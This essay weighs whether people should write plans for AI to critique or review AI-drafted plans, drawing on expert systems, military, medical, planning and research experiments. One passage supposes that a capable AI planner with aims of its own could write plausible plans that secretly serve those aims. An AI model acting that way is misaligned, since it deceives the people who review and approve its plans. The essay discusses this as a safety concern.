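# Should people keep writing the plans once AI plans better?

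## What does it mean for people to propose and AI to critique?

A plan is a set of intended steps toward a goal, specific enough to judge before anyone acts on it. People planning with artificial intelligence (AI) have two main options. They can write the plan and ask the AI what is wrong with it, or they can have the AI write the plan and review it themselves. The choice hardly matters for a shopping list or a birthday party.

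Who writes the first draft of a plan matters more when the plan is for a course of surgery, a military operation or a company's next five years. The draft reflects the knowledge and blind spots of the person or machine that wrote it, and the machine's may be harder to see. But machines write plans quickly. If an AI system's plans are also better than a person's, then requiring people to write the first draft makes that draft slower and worse, and somebody has to work out what the requirement achieves in return.

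### Four jobs

Getting from a goal to a finished result takes four jobs. Proposing means writing the first full draft of a plan. Critiquing means examining the draft and reporting its faults, risks or omissions, without deciding anything. Deciding means choosing which plan goes ahead and in what form. The fourth job is carrying out the plan. People planning alone do all four and rarely notice where one stops and the next starts.

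In the human-proposer arrangement, a person drafts a plan, AI critiques it, and the person revises it and decides. For example, a woman is planning five days in Lisbon with two children and her elderly father. Her draft includes a cheap flight at dawn, a flat in the old town, a museum on Monday, and an afternoon with her father's cousin. An AI system points out that the museum closes on Mondays, that the flat is on the fourth floor with no lift mentioned in the listing, and that the dawn flight means waking the children at three. She moves the museum to Tuesday and finds another flat, but she keeps the flight because the children sleep on planes and the later flight costs twice as much.

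In the AI-proposer arrangement, AI drafts one or more plans, and a person approves, edits, chooses or rejects. The same woman would type in her dates, her budget and the ages of the travelers, get back three complete itineraries, and pick one, perhaps swapping a hotel. She still decides, but she has no draft of her own to compare the itineraries with. None of them includes the cousin, because she never mentioned him, and she will notice the omission only if she happens to think of him while reading. She has saved an evening, though, and the itineraries may well be better than hers in every other respect.

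Who carries out the plan is a separate choice. Under either arrangement she could make the bookings herself or leave them to the AI. (Travel is also the everyday case that the researcher Eric Drexler picks to illustrate "open agencies", in which separate people or AI systems propose, critique, select and implement.)

Proposing and critiquing can overlap. A critic that reports a missing lift has only found a fault, but if it also gives the address of a flat with a lift, it has supplied a small piece of the plan. The earliest critics already made suggestions of this kind.

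### Perry Miller's ATTENDING

The arrangement in which a person proposes and a computer critiques goes back more than forty years. *Critiquing Anesthetic Management* (Miller, 1983) presented ATTENDING, a computer program that critiqued the plans anesthetists make before an operation.

Much of the medical AI of that period consisted of expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge, often as if-then rules, and use it to give advice. One of the best known, MYCIN, took in facts about a patient with an infection and returned a diagnosis and a treatment. ATTENDING also required the doctor's own plan as input.

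*Artificial intelligence research in anesthesia and intensive care* (Rennels and Miller, 1988) describes a program that critiqued anaesthetists' plans. The anaesthetist picked items from menus to describe the patient, the operation, and the planned drugs and techniques, from premedication through to keeping the patient asleep. The program then produced a few paragraphs of English about the plan. In the sample case, a man with severe asthma, who may also be low on blood volume, needs an operation, and the doctor plans to put him to sleep with thiopental. The critique lists two risks, that thiopental could set off a spasm of the airways because of his asthma and that it could lower his blood pressure if he is short of blood. It then raises the alternative of ketamine, which supports blood pressure and opens the airways. The doctor chooses the final plan.

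The program represented the choices open to an anaesthetist as a network. Each link stood for an action, such as giving a certain drug or placing a breathing tube in a certain way, and a route from one end to the other made a complete plan. Each link also had a list of possible risks. The program traced the doctor's route, compared it with routes that might carry fewer risks for this patient, and refined the comparison with rules about context. It then passed the doctor's plan and any alternative worth raising to a module that generated the prose.

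*Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a survey for Canada's defence research agency, notes that ATTENDING checked each part of the doctor's plan against its own solution generator. The program could apparently have proposed its own preferred plan, but its designers chose to make it a critic.

Miller's short conference paper *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983) credits critiquing with potential social, medical and medicolegal advantages (the last concerning legal responsibility for a patient's care) over systems that simulate a physician's decision-making, which in practice amount to "trying to tell a physician how to practice medicine". The paper puts the discussion of risks, and of trade-offs between them, at the centre of the method. It also reports that ATTENDING was in experimental use for teaching anaesthesia residents. Five years later Rennels and Miller added that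 critiquing should prove most useful in fields, like anaesthesia, that leave wide room for differences of practice and for personal judgement. In such fields, a program that insists on one plan will annoy competent doctors who would have chosen another.

Experience with another program, ONCOCIN, supports the social reason. ONCOCIN recommended treatments for cancer patients, and according to Irandoust, its users complained most often that overriding its suggestions was annoying. A doctor's plan might differ only slightly from the program's. The designers therefore reversed the procedure, so that the doctor entered a plan first and the program commented only where the difference seemed significant.

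### Why a weak machine could still be a useful critic

Medical AI in the 1980s was not ready to take over from doctors. Rennels and Miller describe the systems they surveyed, including ATTENDING, as research prototypes and say that none was in operational use in clinics.

Irandoust argues that a machine can be useful as a critic long before it is fit to be a planner. An expert system has to produce a whole answer, so it needs an accurate description of the problem and all the relevant background knowledge, and a change in the field can make it useless. A critic needs information about only some of the ways a plan can go wrong. A spelling checker, for example, catches errors in documents it could not have written. HYDRA, a program that critiqued kitchen designs, had only 24 rules, and one study found that it helped both amateur and expert designers.

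Ignorance costs a critic less than it costs a planner. Suppose a program has rules for half of the faults that plans in some field can have. As a critic, it can catch some of the author's mistakes, and where it has no rule it prints nothing, which leaves the author no worse off than before. As a planner, the same program may put the other half of the faults into the plan. (This assumes that authors don't get careless because a critic is there to catch them, which is not a safe assumption.)

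There is some evidence that critics can cope with missing information. Irandoust cites a simulation by Kuilboer and colleagues, in which human reviewers commented on general practitioners' handling of 87 visits from limited records. The reviewers asked for missing information 90 times. The doctors supplied it for 64% of the requests, and even then the reviewers left 74% of their comments unchanged. But the reviewers were people, and Irandoust doubts that software could fill in the gaps as easily. The survey also concedes that the argument doesn't hold in every field, since a few general rules help a lot in kitchen design, but partial knowledge is often too little to help in medical diagnosis.

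The other attraction of critics was that users kept the decision, since a user's plan stands unless the user changes it. Irandoust points out that programs that give advice, by contrast, put users in an awkward position, because users have to supervise, and sometimes overrule, a machine that is supposedly more competent than they are. People who will have to answer for a decision also resist solutions they had no part in working out.

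However, a machine could be made a critic even when it planned well. Gertner (1996), in *Critiquing*, describes TraumAID, a University of Pennsylvania program that planned the first hours of hospital care for patients with penetrating wounds to the chest or abdomen. Three experienced trauma surgeons compared its plans with the care that real patients had received, without knowing which was which, and preferred the program's plans to a statistically significant extent. Its builders still made it a critic. The surgeons were judging old cases on paper, so their preference does not show that the patients would have done better under the program's plans.

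An early version of TraumAID showed doctors the whole plan on a laptop in the emergency room. The doctors objected that its recommendations mostly matched what they already intended, and that they could not tell which parts deserved their attention. They also had to leave the patient's bedside to use it. Gertner responded with TraumaTIQ, an add-on that inferred the doctor's plan from incoming orders and commented only on problems likely to matter to the patient. Gertner compared its comments on 97 real cases with those of three trauma experts. TraumaTIQ produced about 70% of the comments that at least two experts had made, and about 48% of those that only one had made.

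### When the machine is the better planner

If the machine plans better than the person across most kinds of work, the partial-knowledge argument no longer applies, because it explained how a machine that could not plan might still help. The argument from acceptance weakens too, since it rests on how doctors felt about computers in the 1980s and 1990s, and such feelings change. Gertner had already accepted that direct suggestions work better than a critique when the user is a novice and the main aim is to get the task done. An expert working with a good enough machine planner is in something like a novice's position, so the same reasoning would favour letting the machine propose.

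People keep the decision even when AI writes the proposals. The woman with three itineraries, for example, can refuse all three. Anyone who wants people to go on drafting therefore has to show that drafting gives them something that a right of refusal does not.

Gertner's dissertation gives one possible reason for doctors to plan first. Those who lack confidence might follow a recommended plan blindly, and having to make their own first guards against this. Whether the order of drafting changes people's errors has to be tested, and researchers have run some experiments. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma sort proposals for what clinicians should do when they disagree with an AI system into three approaches: defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask a second human. All three assume that the clinician already has a course of action in mind, but a clinician who has only read the AI's plan may have no alternative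 in mind.

The newer reason for people to draft the plans is that the AI planner may not be trustworthy. It can be better on average and still fail in situations its designers did not foresee, a problem called brittleness. It might also have different aims from the people it works for, and a capable planner could then write a plan that reads well but serves its own aims. Drexler describes the classic version of this worry in AI safety research, in which a single agent forms plans internally, perhaps in a form nobody can read, and acts on them, so that people face something powerful and possibly deceptive. Miller had no reason to worry about this with ATTENDING, which had no aims of its own and could at worst print a misleading paragraph.

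The benefit that human drafting might bring is therefore safety, meaning the harm people avoid because a person wrote the first draft. It also brings two losses. The quality loss is the value lost because a human-drafted plan is worse than the best plan available. An AI critique should recover part of that value, so this loss should be measured after the person has revised the plan. The throughput loss is the time or volume of work lost because people must draft. For a family holiday, that is an evening. For an organisation that could otherwise act on hundreds of plans a day, it could be a large share of the benefit of using AI.

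When people write the plans, the drawbacks are easier to see than the benefit. A slightly worse or slower plan causes some loss nearly every time, and anyone patient enough can measure it. Any safety benefit comes mostly from the few cases where the AI's plan would have gone badly wrong, and nobody finds out which cases those were when a person writes the plan instead.

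## Do AI planners already outperform people?

People get a worse plan by writing it themselves only if the AI would have written a better one. "Better" can mean finished sooner, scoring higher on a goal stated in advance, or better by the standards of the people who have to live with the plan. If a woman asked an AI to plan a family trip to Lisbon, the itinerary could take a minute instead of an evening, cost less than her own, and still disappoint the grandfather who wanted to see his cousin.

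As of December 2026, there is strong evidence that AI plans faster than people. The evidence that its plans score higher is good when the goal can be written down and the result checked, and mixed otherwise. There is very little evidence on whether its plans are better by the standards of the people who live with them. The most important comparisons here are between AI alone and people alone, because people and AI working together is a separate problem.

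### Battle plans

The US Air Force runs a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, in which software teams build planning tools and military staff tackle simulated problems. DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, covered the narrow job of choosing the best available weapon system for a given target. According to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an article from an Air Force press office, the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, with accuracy on par with people's. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

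Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project (and has no connection with the AI model of that name), gave reporters a more cautious account. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says that staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while the tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, about 400 times the rate. But not all of the tools' plans would have worked, and their errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a plan that relies on a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

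Both accounts can be true. If the tools were about as accurate as people and some of the tools' plans failed, then some of the people's plans must have failed too. The tools' errors are a problem because the tools produce so many plans. If a tool offers 300 options per problem and gets 70% of them right, somebody has to find the 90 bad ones. Henley mentions a case of 70% validity, which one change to the algorithm would have raised above 90%. The final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools, so DASH-2 only partly tested machines planning by themselves.

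In DASH-3, that autumn, staff from the US, Canada and the UK had to produce fuller plans, which the military calls courses of action. They had to plan airstrikes, reroute aircraft whose base was damaged, and protect a disabled, drifting navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI systems could generate plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

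These are initial results from the experiment's sponsor. They also compare the best tool from seven teams with ordinary staff, which favours the machines, because the best of seven human crews would presumably have beaten 48% too. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave staff problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Staff also had to use unclassified approximations of the networks and data they knew. The company behind the best tool had adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational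 use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing a plan that people can execute.

Some of this unfairness is realistic, though, because tired people also face unfamiliar problems in war. Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which the people often forgot or misremembered under pressure while the best tools retained all of it. DASH-3 is decent evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat overloaded staff on a new kind of problem, but much weaker evidence about experienced planners who know their equipment and have a day to think.

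The Air Force has since linked several tools together. After an exercise in May 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends again pointed to much faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

### Treatment plans

In medicine, TraumAID's plans were already better than doctors' on paper in the 1990s. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports the best-known recent result. It tested o1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced.

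For treatment plans, the researchers used five written cases drawn from real patients, each followed by questions about what to do next. A panel of 25 physicians had helped to develop the cases and the scoring. The preview version of o1 got a median score of 89%. A group of 46 doctors using conventional resources got 34%. (The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), gave o1 86%, and the word "superhuman" did not survive into the published title.)

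The doctors' scores came from an earlier trial than the model's, and different graders marked the model's answers. More seriously, the blogger allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the marking scheme mostly rewards long lists. One question, about a patient who is losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items, and the scheme deducts nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests. A CT scan of the abdomen earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. A model that lists everything will therefore outscore a doctor who names the few tests that matter most.

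This is a good objection, but list length probably doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that can also write long lists, scored only 42% on the same cases, not far above the doctors. Although o1 may have written longer lists than GPT-4, it was probably also better at the task.

The study's only direct comparison between o1 and doctors used the records of 76 real emergency patients in Boston. At three points in each patient's care, o1 and two senior doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses, and two other doctors scored the lists without knowing their source. At the first point, when the least information was available, o1's list included the right diagnosis or something very close in 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for the doctors. By admission, the figures were 82% for o1 and 79% and 70% for the doctors, so o1's lead over the better doctor had shrunk from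 12 percentage points to 3.

Here the comparison was fairer, but the task was diagnosis, which guides a treatment plan but isn't one. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. He objected to a press release that described emergency room decisions when the task was to give a second opinion.

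The results suggest that AI already beats typical doctors at written questions about treatment, though the 55-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much better it is. But o1 is now an old model, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer ones to do at least as well.

### Formal planning problems

Computer scientists use a purer planning test. They describe the objects, the starting situation, the permitted actions and the goal in a formal language, and the planner must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In a simple case, a truck is in Paris and a package is due in London. A program checks each step of the plan, so nobody has to judge whether it looks sensible.

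Language models used to be bad at planning. As recently as July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) found that even the best of nine models did not plan robustly. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) then tested newer models on 360 new problems of eight types. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the strongest specialised planning program, a winner of the field's 2023 competition, solved 234. GPT-3.5, from a few years earlier, solved none.

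The researchers also replaced every meaningful name, such as "truck" or "drive", with a random string. Gemini still solved 231 problems, which suggests that it was doing more than recalling familiar scenarios. However, it solved all 45 problems of one type but only 16 of 45 of another, where an older planning program solved 34. It also needed far more computing power than the specialised programs, which often finish in seconds on a single processor. The test counted any valid plan as a success, however wasteful.

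No people took this test, but they would probably have lost. Some of the problems involve hundreds of blocks and need more than a thousand steps, so a person working by hand would be slow and would probably make a mistake. However, the researchers had already supplied the goal and the relevant facts, and deciding on those is the hardest part of most human planning.

### Research plans

Research proposals are useful for this question because other people can carry them out and see what happens. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each for research on language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper, which reviewers scored without knowing where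 the idea came from.

Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers rated the AI's higher overall, at 5.4 out of ten against 4.6 for the human ones. Afterwards the AI's ideas scored 3.4 and the human ones 4.0. The AI's scores fell much further, but the final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

That should lower confidence in the Air Force and medical results, because evaluators judged those plans on paper and nobody carried them out. An AI's plan may look better on paper than it is. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, and its successors may have closed the gap.

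More recent evidence on open-ended proposals still favours people. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eleven reviewers scored AI proposals and papers that researchers published in 2026, without being told which was which. The papers averaged 49 out of 100 overall and the AI proposals 39. The gap was widest on whether the idea would succeed, where the papers scored 71 and the AI proposals 50, and it was narrow on presentation.

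The study may understate how well AI plans. The human ideas had already become papers, which weak ideas often never do. The six models were also mostly small or cheap. The best-rated one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 47 overall and beat the human papers on soundness and contribution, but trailed them on expected success. The strongest models of late 2026 could plausibly match the human papers. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the AI proposals were AI-written, and may have marked some down for it.

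Zhong and colleagues also measured how closely AI ideas resemble the ones researchers go on to pursue. The AI ideas reached only 18% of the level of resemblance found between human papers. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that AI ideas covered 28.5% of a field's important keywords for the following year, against 36.5% for human papers that built on the same work. In *IdeaTaste*, reviewers gave lower marks for expected success to proposals with no human counterpart, which suggests that low resemblance reflects bad judgment by the AI rather than good ideas that people had missed.

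AI does much better when somebody else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight tasks in AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model. These tasks are also close to ordinary software work, except that the planner writes no code. The planner describes each experiment in words, and the same AI coding agent carries out everyone's experiments. The planner then reads the results and designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on one high-end chip. This makes the comparison of planning unusually clean, because a good planner who programs badly isn't at a disadvantage.

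Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard, whereas the Air Force compared its best tool with typical staff. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time each planner needed to reach the same score. A planner that needs 10 hours where the expert needed 20 has a ratio of 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a ratio of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the leading models' ratio has doubled about every three months.

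The experts were still better at some things. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Neither the experts' submissions nor the 540 AI submissions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature.

The AI's success seems to depend partly on having a clear score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, so the planner had to work out what a good result would look like. The figure for Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, that drop could be chance, and the experts never tried the harder version, so they might have done worse on it too. Still, the drop is consistent with the poorer results on open-ended proposals.

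A plan may also win on the score and achieve little else. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a contest on the AI safety problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to teach it. The score was the share of the gap between the two models that the training closed. Two human researchers closed 23% in seven days. A team of Claude agents closed 97% after five further days, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, took this as a sign that automating such research is already practical. But The Decoder reported in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the gains then vanished in production.

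It is also unclear how much of that success came from the agents' own planning. People picked the problem and the measure, and gave each of the nine agents a deliberately vague starting direction. Staff gave the Air Force's best tool a similar head start by preparing its data. A vague hint may contribute nothing or be the most valuable input to the whole project, and we can't tell which from the final score. Claims that AI planned something "by itself" therefore need a record of what people told it and when.

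### Better for whom?

None of these experiments tested the plans by the standards of the people who would live with them. The Air Force assessed whether plans were viable and tactically valid. The physicians who helped design the treatment test decided what earned a point. Those standards are sensible, but a patient might judge a plan by different ones.

In one of allenlimd's examples, from another part of the o1 study, the model had to suggest tests for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. It listed more than 30, including a bone marrow biopsy, and called for four specialists. The graders rated the plan "helpful", one step below full marks. A patient who had to undergo all those tests, and possibly pay for them, might rate it much lower.

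Higher scores may still lead to better lives for patients, and people's own plans haven't passed this test either. A short list of treatments doesn't help a patient if it leaves out the right one. But someone still has to check whether higher scores improve patients' lives. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Narang (2026) that the diagnostic results held up on real clinical data, but that this "does not mean that just deploying it makes a difference in patient care". Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, in which researchers would introduce the AI into real care and follow what happens to the patients.

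## Does it matter who drafts first?

Most of those comparisons tested people and machines separately. When they work together, one usually sees the other's answer before giving its own, and the order may matter even though the person makes the final choice. The woman planning Lisbon gains from spending an evening on her own draft only if writing it changes what she notices or what she finally picks.

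Work is human-first when the person records a judgement before seeing the AI's, and AI-first when the AI's answer is there from the start. The usual worry about AI-first work is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees influences their later judgement. If someone planning a family trip starts by reading an AI's itinerary with a hotel by the river, she will probably compare other hotels with that one, and may never ask whether a flat would suit the family better. A language model can also be anchored if it reads her draft before giving its own opinion.

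People who draft first can still drop their own plans. A doctor can write down a diagnosis, then read the AI's and adopt it in full. So a first draft helps only if the person keeps the good parts of it, or if writing it at least helps them judge the AI's answer.

### A computer with a bad route

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports the experiment closest to the question. Thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, rerouted aircraft around bad weather in four simulated cases. They used a program that displayed the weather on a map and calculated the fuel and time that any route would need.

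The researchers randomly gave each pilot one of three versions of the program, with ten pilots per version. In the simplest, the pilot sketched a route by clicking on navigation points, and the program filled in the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes. A fuller version also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The most automated version had all these features and displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

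In one case, the program could mislead pilots into choosing a risky route. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area between Cheyenne and San Antonio. The program treated the forecast as certain, so when its settings allowed no turbulence or rain, it sent the aircraft east, through a gap between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, so the gap might have closed. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes chose this one, compared with three of the ten who could request a route from the program and four of the ten who saw its route automatically.

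The program was brittle. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) list several causes of brittleness. Designers may fail to foresee a situation, deliberately use a simple model because a realistic one would cost too much, misjudge how the system will behave, or make mistakes in building it. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. Here the pilots made the final decision, and eight of the 30 still chose the bad route.

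Nine of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the suggestion worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the ten sketchers, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Several of the nine considered a route to the west but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. The computer's suggestion had become the default, and with no other candidate they went back to it without asking what would happen if the forecast around it was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

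Sketching affected which route pilots chose on the flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of a line of storms. Of the 20 who could get a route from the program, 18 took the one it offered, which passed fairly close to the weather. Only two of the 10 sketchers chose that route, and six chose a more cautious one further north. The sketchers had to build their routes one leg at a time. When they had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or keep going north of the storm, they zoomed in, saw how close the direct leg ran to it, and began to wonder about the forecast. Most of the other pilots saw a finished line on a national map and thought it looked fine.

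Nobody made a mistake on that flight, because all of these routes were reasonable. But the flight is good evidence that drafting, unlike a right of refusal, makes people look at details they skip when they review.

Sketching also had drawbacks. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, four of the ten sketchers went south around a storm and into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three sketchers hadn't opened the wind display. Of the 20 pilots with more help, 19 went north. On the San Antonio flight, one sketcher went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route needed. The sketcher who took the bad route through the gap chose it without any suggestion from the computer. He picked each leg by whether the next stretch looked clear, and never compared the whole route with one to the west.

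Layton and colleagues reject the simple rule that designers should limit automation to keep people involved, because the pilots in their study made errors of their own. A designer has to weigh those errors against the program's.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues say that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. With ten pilots per group, that means four pilots instead of one. If the design made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still turn up about 30% of the time. The evidence for a difference in caution on the Portland flight is much stronger, with a p-value below 0.004. In the last case, a single storm near Dallas with few ways around it, the three groups chose similar routes.

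The 1997 paper adds 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who help plan flights. It found that an early suggestion from the computer affected how people read the situation and judged the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion could strongly push them towards a poor decision. The larger sample makes the pilots' result less likely to be due to chance, although the same team ran both studies with the same flight-planning tool.

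A bigger problem with using this experiment to defend human drafting is that the sketchers never saw the computer's route, so nobody knows whether they would have kept their own after seeing it. They also had no critic. The program's feedback included the fuel left on arrival, but not the fact that they were flying into a headwind. A critic that pointed out the wind might have saved most of the wasted fuel, so the experiment probably overstates how much fuel people would waste by drafting first if an AI checked their drafts.

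A modern AI planner would probably know that forecasts can be wrong. But the Air Force plan that relied on an infrared sensor despite cloud cover had a similar flaw, and a reader who checks only whether a plan makes sense could easily miss it.

### When the drafter sees the machine's answer

Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tried to find out in *Weasel* whether drafting first would also protect military planners. The program Weasel listed the ways an enemy might position its units, given the terrain and the user's assumptions about the enemy. Eighteen people from the US Air Force and Army used it on three scenarios. In one scenario, Weasel's list left out every arrangement in which the enemy defended all the approaches.

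Each planner used three methods, each on different scenarios. In one, they wrote their own list, saw Weasel's, and had to choose between the two. In another, they wrote their own list and could revise it after seeing Weasel's. In the third, they saw Weasel's list before writing anything.

Four of the five planners who repeated Weasel's omission had drafted first, but two of the three methods had the human draft first. If the design was balanced, about 12 planners drafted first on the faulty scenario and six saw Weasel's list first. The omission rates would then be four in 12 and one in six. A difference that small between such small groups is almost no evidence against drafting first.

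Only one planner made the same omission when working by hand. Most of the four must therefore have included the missing arrangements in their own drafts and lost them after seeing Weasel's list, so drafting first doesn't guarantee that people keep what they got right. (The paper also gives the number who repeated the omission as three, so its numbers aren't entirely consistent.) Having to choose between two whole lists may have contributed, because anyone who preferred Weasel's list overall had to accept its gap too.

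The planners' lists got slightly better on average with Weasel's help, even in the faulty scenario, but the gain was not statistically significant. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky plan, which is what the pilots faced. That seems right, because someone with an incomplete list still has some good options, while a pilot who accepts a bad route has to fly it.

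Radiologists did the opposite and mostly kept their first answers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) recruited 19 veterinary radiologists from Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI system gave its confidence in each finding and flagged any that reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their answers before seeing it and could then change them.

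The human-first group, the radiologists who answered first, agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, and the AI-first group agreed on 91%. The gap is small, but agreement was bound to be high because most findings were clearly absent from most X-rays. When the AI flagged a finding, the human-first group marked it 65% of the time and the AI-first group 71%.

The red triangles appeared only when the AI's confidence was at least 60%, so comparing findings just below and just above that threshold gives a sharper test. The AI-first radiologists marked 20% of findings when the AI's confidence was between 55% and 59%, and 48% when it was between 60% and 65%. The triangle doesn't explain the whole rise, because the human-first group's rate also rose, from 25% to 40%, and they had nearly always settled their answers before any triangle appeared. Something in the X-rays themselves presumably accounts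 for that 15-point rise. The AI-first group's rate rose 28 points, so the triangle probably added about 13 points.

Anchoring helped when the AI was right and may have hurt when it was wrong. On findings where experts usually agree with one another, and where the answer key is most reliable, the AI-first group was 96% accurate when the AI was right and the human-first group was 94% accurate. When the AI was wrong, the AI-first group was 62% accurate and the human-first group 66%. The second difference is no larger than the uncertainty in the estimates, so it is weak evidence at best.

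The human-first radiologists were less open to the AI's errors, but they were also less open to its help. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, or about 5% of the answers on which they disagreed with it. When they disagreed, they were also less likely than the AI-first group to say that they would ask a colleague. Yet the AI was better than they were on most measures. Its overall accuracy was 94%, against 90% for the human-first group and 91% for the AI-first group. (Accuracy is a poor guide here, because only 7% of the findings were present. A radiologist who marked nothing on any X-ray would have scored 93%.)

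Anchoring nearly disappeared for findings that needed immediate care. The AI-first group marked 67% of the critical findings that the AI flagged, and the human-first group marked 65%. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Perhaps people look for themselves when a mistake could kill the patient. But Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison after seeing their main results, so it needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

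### When the AI sees the draft

The largest and most recent experiment on order slightly favours letting the AI go first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctor had to list three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, choose a final diagnosis, and propose up to three next steps. The AI, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, analysed the case, compared its answers with the doctor's, and commented on the differences.

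In the human-first group, 43 doctors answered each case using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, and kept or revised what they had written. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors gave the AI the case at the start. The human-first doctors' original answers averaged 75%, which the study uses as its score for doctors working without AI. Their final answers averaged 82%, and the AI-first doctors averaged 85%.

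The AI's score on its own is 87% in the results section but 90% in the abstract, which seems to use the median of 89.5%. The 87% is an average, as are the doctors' scores, so it is the fairer comparison. It puts the gap between unaided doctors and the AI at 12 points. The human-first doctors closed seven of those points, or about 58% of the gap, and the AI-first doctors closed ten, or about 83%. With 90% as the AI's score, the shares would be 47% and 67%.

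The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, though the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But the AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a significant difference with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 16. The researchers called these clinically actionable decisions, and they are the parts of the task closest to a plan. Both groups did equally well at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis.

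AI-first work was also a little faster, at 631 seconds per case against 688, but that difference could be due to chance. Six of the human-first doctors hadn't followed the instructions on every case. Excluding them raised the human-first average to 723 seconds and made the difference statistically significant. The radiologists took an average of about 190 seconds per X-ray in either order.

It isn't surprising that AI-first did well on average, because the AI scored higher than the doctors and a doctor who anchored on its answer would usually improve. The average therefore can't show whether drafting first protects doctors when the AI is wrong, and Everett and colleagues did not split the results by whether the AI was right. They did find that after human-first doctors consulted the AI, their scores on actionable decisions fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36%. So recording their own answer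 first did not always stop doctors from replacing it with a worse one.

The AI also anchored on the doctors. It was told to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the human-first doctors pasted in the case and their answers together. The researchers took 29 cases from each group, covering the same two patients, and checked how often the AI's list contained all three of a human-first doctor's diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the AI had read the doctor's answers and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

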